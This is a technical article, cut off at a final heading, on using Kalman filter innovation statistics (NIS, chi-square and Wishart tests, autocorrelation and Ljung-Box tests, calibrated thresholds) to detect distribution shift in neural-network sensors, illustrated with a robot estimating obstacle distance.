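# Kalman innovation tests as runtime detectors of distribution shift in learned perception and control

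## The Kalman filter, its innovations and distribution shift

A Kalman filter is an algorithm that uses a series of noisy measurements to estimate a quantity that changes over time, such as the position of a spacecraft. At each time step it predicts the next measurement, compares the prediction with the actual measurement, and corrects its estimate by some fraction of the difference. Rudolf Kalman developed the method in the late 1950s. Shlezinger, Revach and colleagues (2024) write in *AI-Aided Kalman Filters* that an extended version tracked the Apollo spacecraft on a navigation computer with very limited computing power, and that the method has since spread to radar, navigation, communications and biomedical engineering.

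The innovation is the difference between the measurement and the filter's prediction of it. As long as the filter's model is right, innovations average zero, their spread matches the one the filter computes in advance, and knowing one innovation doesn't help predict the next. When the model becomes wrong, at least one of these properties usually stops holding. The filter computes innovations anyway, so monitoring them for such changes takes little extra computation, and control engineers have used them to look for broken sensors and actuators since the 1970s.

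Neural networks have given innovation tests a new use. A network that estimates distances from camera images will produce a plausible number for almost any image, even one unlike anything in its training data, and we can't tell from the number alone that the image was unfamiliar. If a Kalman filter takes that number as a measurement, we can use the innovation to check it from outside the network.

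### Predict and update

The filter uses a model with two equations. The first describes how the state x, the vector of quantities to estimate, changes from one time step to the next. The second describes how the measurement z depends on the state.

x(t+1) = F x(t) + w(t)

z(t) = H x(t) + v(t)

The matrix F carries the state forward; for a vehicle, it would add the velocity to the position. The matrix H picks out the part of the state that the sensor measures. The process noise w represents random disturbances to the state and has covariance Q, while the measurement noise v represents sensor error and has covariance R. (A covariance matrix extends the idea of variance from a single number to a vector.) In practice, as Shlezinger and colleagues point out, the noise terms represent both real randomness and errors in the equations. For instance, a constant-velocity model of a car is a crude approximation,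 and the process noise has to account for its errors.

Between measurements the filter stores an estimate of the state, m⁺, and the covariance of that estimate's error, P⁺. In the **predict** step it moves both forward in time:

m(t) = F m⁺(t−1)

P(t) = F P⁺(t−1) F' + Q

The prime denotes a transposed matrix. The added Q means that time passing without a measurement makes the state less certain. When the measurement arrives, the **update** step begins with the innovation ν and its expected covariance S:

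ν(t) = z(t) − H m(t)

S(t) = H P(t) H' + R

S has two parts because an innovation can be large for two reasons: the prediction was off (HPH') or the sensor was off (R). The filter then computes the gain K, which sets how much of the innovation goes into the new estimate, and applies it:

K(t) = P(t) H' S(t)⁻¹

m⁺(t) = m(t) + K(t) ν(t)

P⁺(t) = P(t) − K(t) S(t) K(t)'

For a single quantity that the sensor measures directly, the gain reduces to P/(P + R). If the prediction is much less certain than the sensor, the gain is close to one and the estimate moves almost all the way to the measurement. If the sensor is much less certain, the gain is close to zero and the estimate barely moves.

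One feature of these formulas matters a great deal for monitoring. The measurements appear nowhere in the expressions for P, S and K, which depend only on F, H, Q, R and the starting covariance. S is therefore a forecast from the model alone. However badly the predictions turn out, S stays where it was, and that is why a comparison of the actual innovations with S is informative. (Many real systems are nonlinear. The extended Kalman filter handles them by replacing F and H with local linear approximations, and S is then approximate too.)

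### A robot, a camera and a distance

The running example from here on is a robot with a camera and a neural network that estimates the distance in metres to the obstacle ahead from each image. The true distance follows a random walk, changing at each step by an independent random amount with mean zero and variance 0.5. The network's error has mean zero and variance 1. So F and H are both 1, Q is 0.5 and R is 1.

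The filter's uncertainty soon settles to a constant level. To find it, write P for the predicted error variance. The update gives P⁺ = P − K²S, which with K = P/(P + 1) and S = P + 1 simplifies to P⁺ = P/(P + 1). The next prediction adds 0.5. At the steady level this must return the value it started from:

P = P/(P + 1) + 0.5

Multiplying out gives P² − 0.5P − 0.5 = 0, or (P − 1)(P + 0.5) = 0. A variance cannot be negative, so P = 1. The other nominal values follow at once:

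| Quantity | Steady value |
|---|---|
| Predicted error variance, P | 1 |
| Innovation variance, S = P + R | 2 |
| Gain, K = P/S | 0.5 |
| Updated error variance, P⁺ | 0.5 |

The filter's initial uncertainty soon has little effect. If the predicted variance of the distance starts at 100, it falls to 1.49 before the second measurement and to 1.10, 1.02 and 1.006 before the next three. More generally, under two technical conditions on the model, the filter converges to a unique steady state whatever the initial errors. Kailath (1974), in *A View of Three Decades of Linear Filtering Theory*, counts this result among Kalman's main contributions.

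For example, if the filter predicts 10 metres and the network outputs 12, the innovation is 2 metres. With a gain of one half, the new estimate is 11 metres. The innovation's expected standard deviation is the square root of S, about 1.4 metres, so an innovation of 2 metres is not unusual. An innovation of 6 metres would be more than four standard deviations from zero.

### Why a correct model gives white innovations

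*Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) lists the conditions for a correct model. The motion and measurement equations must be right, and the covariances in the filter must equal the true ones. The motion and measurement noises must be Gaussian with mean zero, independent over time, independent of each other and independent of the initial estimation error. Under these assumptions, the innovations are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance S, and they are white, meaning uncorrelated over time.

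The reasons are short enough to give. Write e = x − m for the error of the prediction. Substituting the measurement equation into the definition of the innovation gives

ν = z − Hm = H(x − m) + v = He + v

The mean is zero because the filter starts from an unbiased estimate and both noises have zero mean. The error e depends only on earlier noise, so it is independent of the current sensor error v. Their covariances therefore add, and S is the sum of HPH' from the prediction and R from the sensor.

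The innovations are white, meaning that each is uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The error of a best linear estimate is uncorrelated with the data used to form the estimate, because any remaining correlation could be used to reduce the error further. Hence e(t) is uncorrelated with every measurement before time t. It is also uncorrelated with earlier innovations, which are linear combinations of those measurements. The new sensor error v(t) is likewise uncorrelated with the past. Anderson and Moore (1979) give the full proof in their textbook on filtering.

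In the robot example one can watch the cancellation happen. The prediction error obeys e(t+1) = (1 − K)e(t) − Kv(t) + w(t), so the covariance between neighbouring innovations is

(1 − K)P − KR = 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0

Only the right gain for the true noise levels balances prediction error against sensor error. A smaller gain would leave part of the old prediction error uncorrected, and successive innovations would tend to share a sign. A larger gain would feed too much sensor error into the estimate, and successive innovations would tend to alternate in sign.

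Anderson and Moore also prove a converse, that for Gaussian data and under mild conditions, a predictor is optimal if and only if its prediction errors are white and have mean zero. Correlated innovations therefore mean that the data still contain predictable information that the filter is not using.

Each property can be tested on its own. *Model-Based Detection of Anomalous Events in Submarine Cables Using Distributed Deformation Sensing* (2026) tests the mean. Its Kalman filter tracks a cable's deformation. In normal operation no lasting local force acts on the cable, so the innovations average zero. An unexpected external force biases the innovations, and the method checks for this bias by averaging them over a sliding window. Other tests compare the size of the innovations with S, or check whether innovations at different times are correlated.

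These tests detect different changes, as two variations on the robot example show. Suppose first that both noise variances double, to 1 for the motion and 2 for the network, while the filter keeps its old settings. The gain of 0.5 is still optimal because it depends only on the ratio of the two variances. The innovations therefore stay white, and a whiteness test alone would miss the change, but their variance rises to 4, twice the filter's predicted value of 2. Now suppose instead that the motion variance doubles to 1 while the network's error variance falls to 0.5. The innovation variance is still 2, so a test of size alone would miss this change, but neighbouring innovations now have a correlation of 0.25.

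If the noise is not Gaussian, the innovations still have zero mean and are uncorrelated, according to Anderson and Moore, provided the filter has the right means and covariances. However, the innovations are no longer Gaussian, so the exact probabilities that many alarm thresholds rely on no longer hold. The Gaussian assumption is quite good for some conventional sensors. Gustafsson, in *Statistical Signal Processing Approaches to Fault Detection*, shows error histograms for nine channels of a small inertial sensor, and a Gaussian curve fits them well. There is less reason to expect this of a neural network, whose errors depend on what is in the image and may persist over many similar frames.

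Innovations also keep all the information in the measurements. Gevers and Kailath (1973), in *An Innovations Approach to Least-Squares Estimation*, describe them as a whitened version of the observations and show that anyone who has the filter's equations can rebuild the measurements from the innovations. Any test on the raw measurements thus has an equivalent on the innovations, which is usually far simpler to state because the innovations are white noise in the normal case.

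Here, "residual" means any difference between an observed and a predicted quantity, and the Kalman filter's innovation is one example. Statisticians often use the word more narrowly, for the difference that remains after the update. In the robot example, that difference is exactly half the innovation, so a threshold meant for one would be badly wrong for the other.

Kailath's survey traces the name "innovations" to Wiener, Masani and Kallianpur in the mid-1950s, and the sequence itself to Paul Lévy's work in the 1930s. In *An innovations approach to least-squares estimation*, Kailath (1968) used innovations to build a general method that first whitens the data by a reversible operation, then solves the easier problem that remains. He credited this approach to Bode and Shannon. Mehra and Peschon (1971) applied innovations to fault detection in *An innovations approach to fault detection and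 diagnosis in dynamic systems*.

### Distribution shift

A fault in a classical sensor is something like a broken wire or a drifting offset. A learned component can also go wrong while every part of it works as designed, because of distribution shift, which is a change after deployment in the inputs the component receives or in how those inputs relate to the truth. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines distribution shift as a difference between the training and test distributions, and separates it into covariate shift, label shift and concept shift. For the robot, the input is an image and the "label" is the true distance.

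- **Covariate shift** changes which images the network receives, while any given image still corresponds to the same distances as before. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. They list other causes too, among them a camera that produces blurred images, a sensor mounting that degrades and vibrates, and more rain or fog than the designers allowed for.
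- **Label shift** changes how often each distance occurs, while an obstacle at a given distance looks the same as ever. A robot that moves from a hall with long aisles to a cramped storeroom meets this kind.
- **Concept shift** changes the relation between image and distance itself. If a technician fits a lens with a longer focal length, an image that used to mean six metres now means something farther away.

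Papers use these terms differently. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), for example, applies "concept shift" to the appearance of classes that were absent from training. Hodge and colleagues also distinguish inputs outside a system's intended operating conditions from inputs that fall within those conditions but are poorly covered by the training data. A Chinese traffic sign is outside the conditions that the designers of a European car planned for. A rare European sign is within them, but the network may have seen too few examples to learn it. The distinction matters when someone has to act on an alarm, because better training data would address the rare sign, while the Chinese sign indicates that the car is in the wrong place.

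The Kalman filter in the example receives one number per image, not the image itself, so a shift can affect the innovations only by changing the errors in that number or the way the true distance changes. If fog rolls in and the network's estimates stay accurate, the innovations stay normal and there is no alarm. That is arguably the right outcome for a safety monitor, but the wrong one for someone who wants to know about the fog. If the robot drives onto ice and the distance starts to change more erratically, the innovations grow even though the network is as accurate as before. Because an innovation compares a sensor reading with a motion model's prediction, a large one can come from a fault in either.

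### False alarms and detection delay

Innovations are random even in normal operation, so any test will sometimes raise a false alarm, which is an alarm when nothing has changed. The threshold controls how often this happens. Gustafsson works out a simple case in which the residual has two components, scaled so that in normal operation they are independent and each has variance 1. The probability that the residual's length exceeds a threshold h is then exp(−h²/2). For h = 3 this is about 1.1 percent, which at ten measurements a second means a false alarm roughly every nine seconds. Raising h to 5 increases the interval to more than seven hours. The average run length, which is the mean number of time steps between false alarms, is therefore often more useful than the probability at a single step.

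With a high threshold, small shifts go undetected or take longer to detect. The detection delay is the time between a change and the alarm it causes. If a robot approaches an obstacle at one metre per second and takes ten measurements a second, it travels two metres during a delay of twenty steps.

Pooling several measurements reduces both kinds of error but takes longer. Gustafsson illustrates this with a simulated electric motor that can have an offset in either its input voltage or its speed sensor. His method computes residuals from a sliding window of data rather than from a Kalman filter, but the trade-off is the same. With a window of two time steps, the method mistakes one fault for the other with probability 0.005, and this probability falls steeply as the window grows. But a longer window takes longer to fill with data from after the fault. He calls this "the basic performance trade-off",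 and no choice of test eliminates it.

These calculations assume that the nominal distribution is known exactly. It seldom is, because the noise terms have to absorb so much modelling error, so engineers often set thresholds using data recorded while the system works as intended. The false-alarm rate is then reliable only to the extent that the recording is representative of normal operation.

### Where the learned component sits

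A neural network can serve as the sensor, supply the filter's gain, or serve as the predictor. How much of the theory above still applies depends on the network's role.

**The network as sensor.** The robot example uses this arrangement. The network converts an image, or some other input too complicated for a measurement equation, into a low-dimensional vector z, and an ordinary Kalman filter treats z as Hx plus noise with covariance R. Shlezinger and colleagues write this relation with an "approximately equal" sign, and the method depends on how accurate that approximation is. The filter equations, including the one for S, don't change, but R becomes doubtful. The designer may fix R from validation data or set it at each step from the covariance that the network outputs as an estimate of the uncertainty in z.

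In KalmanNet, which *Adaptive Learned State Estimation based on KalmanNet* (2026) describes and builds on, the filter still predicts each measurement and computes the innovation. A recurrent neural network (one with an internal memory) then supplies the gain, so the designer does not need to know Q and R. The network is trained to make the state estimates accurate, without being given correct gain values. Its memory may track something like a covariance, but the filter no longer explicitly computes P or S, and without S there is no reference for judging whether an innovation is too large. Learning the gain also does not remove the problem of distribution shift, because the learned filter stays specialised to its training conditions (*Change-Aware Self-Adaptive AI-Aided Kalman Filters With Neural Change Point Detection*, 2026).

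**The network as predictor.** The network replaces the motion model. In the version closest to a standard filter, it learns only the function that moves the state forward, and a Kalman-type filter performs the remaining steps with its usual covariances. Other versions have no Kalman filter, and the network predicts the next camera image or the next latent (its internal vector for an image or a state). The difference between prediction and observation is then a residual, not an innovation in the strict sense. Neither its whiteness nor its spread follows from a theorem, so its normal behaviour has to be estimated from nominal data.

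## Testing the size of the innovations

The most direct test compares the innovation's actual size with S, the spread that the filter expected. The normalised innovation squared (NIS) puts this comparison into one number:

NIS(t) = ν(t)' S(t)⁻¹ ν(t)

For the robot, the NIS is the squared innovation divided by its expected variance, ν²/S. If S is 2 m², an innovation of 2 metres gives an NIS of 2, and one of 6 metres gives 18. If the network also estimated the obstacle's bearing, the innovation would have one component in metres and one in degrees. The inverse of S cancels the units, so the NIS would still be a single number.

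### The chi-square distribution

To find out how large the NIS should be in normal operation, factor S as BB', where B is a matrix square root of S, and define u = B⁻¹ν. For a single measurement, u is just the innovation divided by its expected standard deviation. If the filter's model is right, the covariance of u is

B⁻¹ S (B')⁻¹ = B⁻¹ B B' (B')⁻¹ = I

The components of u therefore have variance 1 and are uncorrelated. Since they are also Gaussian with mean zero, they are independent. The NIS is the sum of their squares:

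ν' S⁻¹ ν = u'u = u₁² + u₂² + … + uₙ²

By definition, the sum of the squares of n independent standard Gaussian variables has a chi-square distribution with n degrees of freedom. Its mean is n and its variance is 2n.

The single-step test raises an alarm when the NIS exceeds a high quantile of this distribution. With one measurement per step, the threshold is 3.84 for a false-alarm probability of 5 percent and 6.63 for 1 percent. For the robot, 3.84 corresponds to an innovation of about 2.8 metres in either direction. *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) uses this test on a scalar measurement of each robot's progress. After a fault, the system moves a robot's label back towards "healthy" only after a set number of consecutive samples without a trigger, to keep isolated false alarms from making the diagnosis flicker.

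The windowed test adds the NIS over the last k steps. Because innovations from a correct filter are independent over time, the sum also has a chi-square distribution, with nk degrees of freedom. Some engineers use the average instead and divide the thresholds by k, which gives the same test.

### When the network's error variance quadruples

Suppose the robot enters fog and the variance of the network's error rises from 1 to 4. The filter keeps its gain of 0.5 and continues to compute S as 2. At the first foggy measurement, the innovation variance is 1 + 4 = 5, because the prediction still comes from clear-weather data. After that, the noisier measurements begin to corrupt the predictions too. The variance of the prediction error settles where

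P = (1 − K)²P + K²R + Q = 0.25P + 0.25 × 4 + 0.5

which gives P = 2. The innovation variance is then 2 + 4 = 6, and the mean NIS is 6/2 = 3, compared with 1 in normal operation.

A single innovation is a poor guide to a variance, even one that has tripled. The NIS now behaves like three times a chi-square variable with one degree of freedom, so it exceeds 3.84 only when that variable exceeds 1.28, which happens about 26 percent of the time. Roughly three out of four measurements in the fog therefore pass the test.

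Longer windows do much better:

| Window (steps) | Degrees of freedom | 5% threshold on the sum | Chance of exceeding it in the fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.84 | about 26% |
| 5 | 5 | 11.07 | about 60% |
| 10 | 10 | 18.31 | about 81% |
| 20 | 20 | 31.41 | about 96% |

The last column is for windows that lie entirely in the fog. Its figures assume that the innovations are independent, although neighbouring ones have a correlation of −1/6 because the gain no longer suits the noise. This correlation has little effect on sums of squares. Consecutive positions of a sliding window share most of their data, so false alarms tend to come in clusters.

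### What high and low values suggest

*Online tests of Kalman filter consistency* (Piché, 2014) analyses a simple case in which several sensors measure one quantity. In that case, a normalized innovation squared (NIS) that is too large means that the filter's measurement noise covariance, R, is too small or its prediction is wrong. An NIS that is too small means that R is too large and the prediction is right.

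The NIS alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations for a high value. If the network is working perfectly but the robot starts driving towards the obstacle at one metre per step, a random walk with mean zero doesn't anticipate the motion. Each update removes half of the prediction's lag and each step adds another metre, so the lag settles at two metres. The innovations still have variance 2, but their mean is now −2, so the mean NIS is (2 + 2²)/2 = 3, the same as in the fog.

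Practitioners' labels can obscure this. *Real-time Estimator of Actuator Control and Health (REACH)* (2026) uses a windowed NIS to tune the noise settings of a filter for a soft robot modelled on an eel. It calls the filter "biased" if the average is above the upper bound and "too conservative" if it is below the lower one. In the fog, though, the average would be too high without any bias. Or describes the usual, more cautious reading, that a mean NIS well above n indicates that the filter underestimates the uncertainty of its innovations. Even this reading holds only if the average includes every innovation, since a gate that rejects the largest ones lowers it.

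A low NIS often means only that the filter responds slowly because it gives good measurements too little weight, but it can also indicate a serious failure. If the network gets stuck and returns the same distance for every image, the filter's estimate converges to that distance. The innovation halves at every step and the NIS falls by a factor of four, so a test with only an upper threshold raises no alarm while the robot keeps driving. A two-sided test over twenty steps would catch the failure, because the sum would soon fall below 9.59, the lower 2.5 percent point. As a related safeguard, the multi-robot system flags a robot as stalled when its estimated rate of progress stays near zero, even if the NIS is below the threshold.

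### Why extra sensors help with only one kind of noise

An identity in Piché's paper seems at first to offer a way of telling prediction errors from sensor errors:

NIS = (m⁺ − m)' P⁻¹ (m⁺ − m) + (z − Hm⁺)' R⁻¹ (z − Hm⁺)

The first term measures how far the update moved the estimate, relative to the prediction's uncertainty. The second measures how far the updated estimate is from the measurement, relative to the sensor's noise. With one measurement per step, however, the gain fixes the ratio of the two terms in advance, and for the robot they are always equal, regardless of what went wrong.

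Piché's simulations show the consequence. A target moves along a line with random accelerations, and a filter that tracks its position and velocity assumes a value of 1 for both the process noise and the measurement noise. Piché changed the true noise levels, ran the filter for 100 steps, and counted how often the NIS fell outside two-sided 95 percent bounds. He then repeated this with five independent measurements of the position at each step. Each cell gives the share of steps below the lower bound, then the share above the upper bound:

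| True noise | One measurement per step | Five measurements per step |
|---|---|---|
| As the filter assumes | 2%, 3% | 2%, 3% |
| Process noise 10 times larger | 0%, 27% | 0%, 28% |
| Measurement noise 10 times larger | 2%, 27% | 0%, 95% |
| Process noise 10 times smaller | 2%, 0% | 2%, 0% |
| Measurement noise 10 times smaller | 3%, 0% | 56%, 0% |

Each figure comes from only 100 steps, so differences of a few points mean little. But the jump from 27 to 95 percent is far too large to be chance, and chance doesn't explain the lack of a similar jump for process noise either.

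The explanation is that five sensors share one prediction. If the prediction is off, all five innovations shift together. If the sensors are noisy, the innovations also disagree with one another. For n sensors of the same quantity, the NIS separates into these two effects:

NIS = n v/R + ν̄²/(P + R/n)

Here ν̄ is the average of the n innovations and v is their variance around that average. With five sensors, the first term has four degrees of freedom and the second has one. Extra measurement noise inflates both terms, but extra process noise inflates only the second, so the test has to detect it despite the random variation from the first term's four degrees of freedom.

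Several neural networks may not provide the same benefit. Piché's five measurement errors are independent, but five networks whose inputs are degraded by the same fog may well err in the same direction. A shared error moves all the innovations together, as a bad prediction does, so the extra networks then add little.

Piché also proposes a variant that compares the measurement with the updated estimate instead of the prediction. With five measurements per step, the variant fell below its lower bound 92 percent of the time when the measurement noise was ten times smaller, compared with 56 percent for the NIS. When nothing was wrong, the variant did so 6 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the NIS.

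### What a single number hides

When the measurement has several components, errors of opposite kinds can cancel in the NIS. Forsling, Julier and Hendeby (2024), in *Matrix-Valued Measures and Wishart Statistics for Target Tracking Applications*, give a small example. It concerns estimation errors, but the algebra is the same for innovations. The true variances of two components are 8 and 2, and their covariance is 1. The filter has both variances right but assumes that the covariance is zero. After scaling by the filter's own covariance, the true covariance matrix is

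[ 1  0.25 ]
[ 0.25  1 ]

This matrix has eigenvalues of 1.25 and 0.75, which are the variances along its two principal directions. The variance of the errors is 25 percent too high in one direction and 25 percent too low in the other. The two eigenvalues average exactly 1, so the scalar statistic has the same mean as it would with a correct filter.

Forsling and colleagues therefore keep the whole matrix, averaging uu' over a window, where u is again the normalised innovation. The trace of this NIS matrix is the average NIS, so the matrix contains everything the scalar test uses. For a correct filter, the matrix should be close to the identity, and they test its smallest and largest eigenvalues. The thresholds come from the Wishart distribution, which generalises the chi-square distribution to matrices.

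Forsling and colleagues tested this on a simulated target whose random accelerations had four times the assumed variance along one axis and a quarter of it along the other. The largest eigenvalue, averaged over 10,000 runs, crossed its 99.5 percent bound after about 30 steps, while the mean eigenvalue, which is equivalent to the ordinary NIS, gave no comparable signal. After 30 to 40 steps, the eigenvector for the largest eigenvalue pointed along the axis with the excess noise, with a standard deviation of less than ten degrees. The matrix can therefore help identify which part of the model to fix, although they leave using it for retuning to future work.

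Haydon and Brashar, in *A Monitor for Correlated Kalman Filter Innovations*, test the same matrix in another way. For a window of L steps, their statistic simplifies to

L × Σ (λᵢ − ln λᵢ − 1)

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the sample covariance of u. Each term is zero when its eigenvalue is 1 and positive otherwise, so an eigenvalue that is too large can't cancel one that is too small. For a correct filter with n components and a long enough window, the statistic has approximately a chi-square distribution with n(n + 1)/2 degrees of freedom.

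In their first simulation, two components had the correct variance of 1 but a correlation of 0.5. Over windows of 100 samples, the new test detected the correlation 99 percent of the time, while the single-step and windowed tests each detected it less than 2 percent. The gap is unsurprising given the formula, because eigenvalues of 1.5 and 0.5 give an expected value near 29, well above the 1 percent threshold of 11.3 for three degrees of freedom.

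Their second simulation is closer to a real shift. Atmospheric effects give two satellite range measurements a correlation of 0.9, but the filter assumes they are independent. With one pair of measurements per second, the new test had flagged all 100 runs by 26 seconds, while the windowed NIS was outside its bounds in only about 6 percent of runs at any given time. The approximation needs a window at least about five times as long as the number of components. Neither matrix test adds anything for the robot that measures a single distance, because a one-by-one matrix has only one eigenvalue.

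### Thresholds when the errors are not Gaussian

All the thresholds so far come from the chi-square distribution and therefore assume Gaussian innovations. A network's errors might instead be small on most frames and large on a few. For example, the normalised innovation might have a variance of 0.5 in 95 percent of frames and 10.5 in the other 5 percent, which keeps both the overall variance and the mean NIS at 1. *Generalized chi-squared detector for LTI systems with non-Gaussian noise* (2019) handles such mixtures of Gaussians by combining the false-alarm rates of their components. For this mixture, the chi-square threshold for a 5 percent false-alarm rate gives 3.3 percent, which is tolerable. But the threshold for 1 percent gives 2.2 percent, and the threshold for 0.1 percent gives 1.5 percent, fifteen times the intended rate. The chi-square approximation is therefore worst for monitors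 that must rarely raise a false alarm, because their thresholds lie in the far tail.

Checking the mean NIS would not reveal this problem, but checking the whole distribution would expose the heavy tail. Lilly-Salkowski judges the filters for NASA's Aqua and Aura satellites this way, using a chi-square statistic, in *Filter Tuning Using the Chi-squared Statistic*. For filters that represent their uncertainty as a mixture of Gaussians, Ahmed, Burks and colleagues (2023) derive the exact distribution that replaces the chi-square in *Exact Consistency Tests for Gaussian Mixture Filters using Normalized Deviation Squared Statistics*.

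If the shape of the distribution is unknown, a threshold of n/α still keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α, provided S is right. The NIS then has a mean of n whatever the distribution, and a non-negative quantity with mean n can exceed n/α with probability at most α. *Distributionally Robust Tuning of Anomaly Detectors in Cyber-Physical Systems with Stealthy Attacks* (2019) derives this threshold and shows that no lower one gives the same guarantee for every distribution. However, the higher threshold makes the test much less sensitive. For the robot and a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the threshold rises from 3.84 to 20, and the chance that a single measurement in the fog exceeds it drops from 26 percent to about 1 percent.

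The other option is to estimate the distribution from nominal data. Fioravanti, Mazzá and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *Model-Based Detection of Anomalous Events in Submarine Cables* when the environmental forces on their cable are non-Gaussian or correlated over time. The threshold can be set to the ⌈(1 − α)(N + 1)⌉-th smallest of N recorded nominal values, where the brackets mean rounding up. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) uses this rule to calibrate a detector of unfamiliar inputs. With 99 values and α at 5 percent, the threshold is the 95th smallest. If a new nominal value is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks among the old ones, it exceeds the threshold with a probability of 5 percent. This argument doesn't assume a Gaussian distribution or require S to be right. The threshold can be computed from recorded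 innovations alone, without true distances.

Setting the threshold for a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent takes at least 999 recorded values, and with exactly 999 the threshold is the largest of them. The 5 percent rate is also an average over all the recordings one might have made. Across different sets of 99 values, the true false-alarm rate has a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. *Finite sample guarantees for quantile estimation* (Umsonst, Ruths and Sandberg, 2021) calculates how many samples bring the rate close to its target. Its tightest formula requires 2,180 independent samples to be within one percentage point of 5 percent with 95 percent confidence, which is less than four minutes of driving for the robot.

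The requirement that samples be independent is difficult to meet. Umsonst and colleagues repeated the calibration 1,000 times on simulated data. With independent samples from a chi-square distribution, the false-alarm rate fell outside the one-point band in 4.2 percent of the repetitions, in line with the 5 percent allowed. With consecutive outputs of a CUSUM detector, whose running sum makes neighbouring values similar, it fell outside the band in 34.1 percent. Sums over overlapping windows are also dependent, as are network errors that persist from frame to frame.

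Their remedy is to record for longer and calibrate on a random subset, which will contain few neighbouring samples. They tried it on a laboratory device with two heaters held at 40 °C, using about three and three-quarter hours of data. The rate fell outside the band in only 4.64 percent of 10,000 random splits. This is good evidence that subsampling deals with short-term correlation. However, the test data came from the same session as the calibration data, so the experiment did not test how well the threshold would hold on another day.

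One can also treat a whole run as a single data point. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) calibrates a monitor for robot policies on complete successful runs, with a threshold that varies during the run. The guarantee limits the share of successful runs that contain any false alarm, and it holds even if the time steps within a run are correlated. But a hundred runs count as only a hundred samples, and the new runs must still be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that shuffling old and new together would not change their joint distribution. *Conformalized Kalman Filters for State Estimation with Trustworthy Confidence Regions* (Weisman, Shlezinger and Laufer-Goldshtein, 2026) recalibrates a filter's confidence regions for the state, and also offers a choice between guarantees per time step and per run. The method needs recordings of both the true state and the measurements.

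Even when the data are exchangeable, a threshold that gives the intended false alarm rate on average can give very different rates in different conditions. Suppose half of the robot's nominal data come from daylight, with an error variance of 1, and half from dim evenings, with a variance of 4, while the filter uses its daylight settings throughout. A threshold set for 5 percent false alarms on the pooled data is about 8.3, and it produces false alarms on 0.4 percent of daytime measurements and 9.6 percent of evening ones. If fog then quadruples the daytime error variance, a single measurement exceeds this threshold only 9.6 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for a threshold set on daytime data alone.

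## Testing whether the innovations are correlated over time

The NIS ignores the order of the innovations. Shuffling the innovations in a window doesn't change the sum of their squares, so a size test cannot distinguish a run of errors in one direction from errors that alternate in direction. Whiteness tests use the order. Seago and Vallado remark in *Goodness-of-Fit Tests for Sequential Orbit Determination* that engineers often mention the need for white innovations but seem rarely to test for it.

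### The sample autocorrelation

Take N normalised innovations u from a sensor with one measurement per step. Their sample autocorrelation at lag k is

r(k) = Σ u(t) u(t+k) / Σ u(t)²

The sum in the numerator includes all pairs of innovations that are k steps apart. r(1) is positive when neighbouring innovations tend to share a sign and negative when they tend to alternate. For white innovations and large N, r(k) is approximately Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/N, so it falls within ±1.96/√N about 95 percent of the time. For 400 measurements, which the robot takes in 40 seconds, this range is ±0.098.

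The ratio stays the same if S is wrong by a constant factor. Seago and Vallado note that this helps when a filter discards measurements with very large innovations, as many do. Discarding them makes the variance of the remaining innovations too small, which upsets any test that relies on S, but the autocorrelation is scaled by the observed variance. Discarded measurements also leave gaps, as do dropped camera frames. To handle gaps, Seago and Vallado place the innovations on a regular time grid and pair them by the time between them instead of by their position in the list.

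This formula doesn't subtract the mean, so a steady bias also looks like correlation. When the robot drives towards the obstacle at one metre per step, the innovations have mean −2 and variance 2, and the expected autocorrelation is about 4/6, or 0.67, at every lag. Subtracting the sample mean first removes this effect, and a separate test of the mean can then check for bias.

Checking many lags one by one produces too many false alarms. With ten lags and a 5 percent test on each, the chance that at least one falls outside its band is about 40 percent. The Ljung-Box test pools the first m lags into one statistic:

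LB = N(N + 2) Σ r(k)² / (N − k), summed over k = 1 to m

For white innovations, this statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution with m degrees of freedom, so the 5 percent threshold for ten lags is 18.31. Pooling the lags can reveal patterns that a test at lag one alone would miss. For example, a vibration that repeats every four frames contributes nothing to the correlation at lag one but makes the correlation at lag two negative. Seago and Vallado caution that the test has a reputation for low power with fewer than 100 samples.

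A monitor can also update its autocorrelation estimate at every step. In *A Single-Pass Noise Covariance Estimation Algorithm in Nonswitching Multiple-Model Adaptive Kalman Filters* (2024), Kim, Bienkowski and colleagues multiply the old estimate of each lagged product by a constant λ slightly below one, then add 1 − λ times the newest product. With λ = 0.99, the result is about as precise as an average over 199 measurements.

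### What the sign of the correlation indicates

If the filter keeps a fixed gain K while the noise changes, the correlation between innovations follows from the two equations used earlier, ν(t) = e(t) + v(t) and e(t+1) = (1 − K)e(t) − Kv(t) + w(t). Write C(k) for the covariance between innovations k steps apart, and let P now stand for the prediction's actual error variance, which may differ from the value that the filter computes. Then

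C(0) = P + R

C(1) = (1 − K)P − KR = P − K C(0)

Each further lag multiplies the covariance by 1 − K, which is one half for the robot. Kim and colleagues give the matrix version of this formula, which holds for any stable fixed gain if both noises are white.

The fog quadruples the network's error variance, which makes P equal to 2 and C(0) equal to 6. C(1) is therefore 2 − 3 = −1, and the lag-one correlation is −1/6, or about −0.17. The gain of one half is too large for a sensor this noisy, so successive innovations tend to alternate in sign.

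Suppose instead that the network is as accurate as before but the process variance quadruples from 0.5 to 2, perhaps because the obstacle is a person who has started to run about. P settles at 3 and C(0) at 4, so C(1) is 3 − 2 = 1 and the correlation is +0.25. The same gain is now too small, so successive innovations tend to share a sign. The NIS is too high in both cases, but the correlation is negative when the sensor has become less accurate and positive when the obstacle has started moving faster.

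Diagnosing the shift this way takes more measurements than detecting it. The lag-one test needs about 280 measurements to detect a correlation of −0.17 with 80 percent probability at the 5 percent level, and about 125 to detect one of +0.25. The windowed NIS test detected the fog 96 percent of the time with only 20 measurements. So the NIS test will usually raise the alarm, and the autocorrelation will help explain it half a minute later. Pooling several lags would slow the diagnosis further, because most of the correlation is at lag one. With 280 measurements, a Ljung-Box test on ten lags detects the fog only a little more than half the time.

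### From correlations to noise variances

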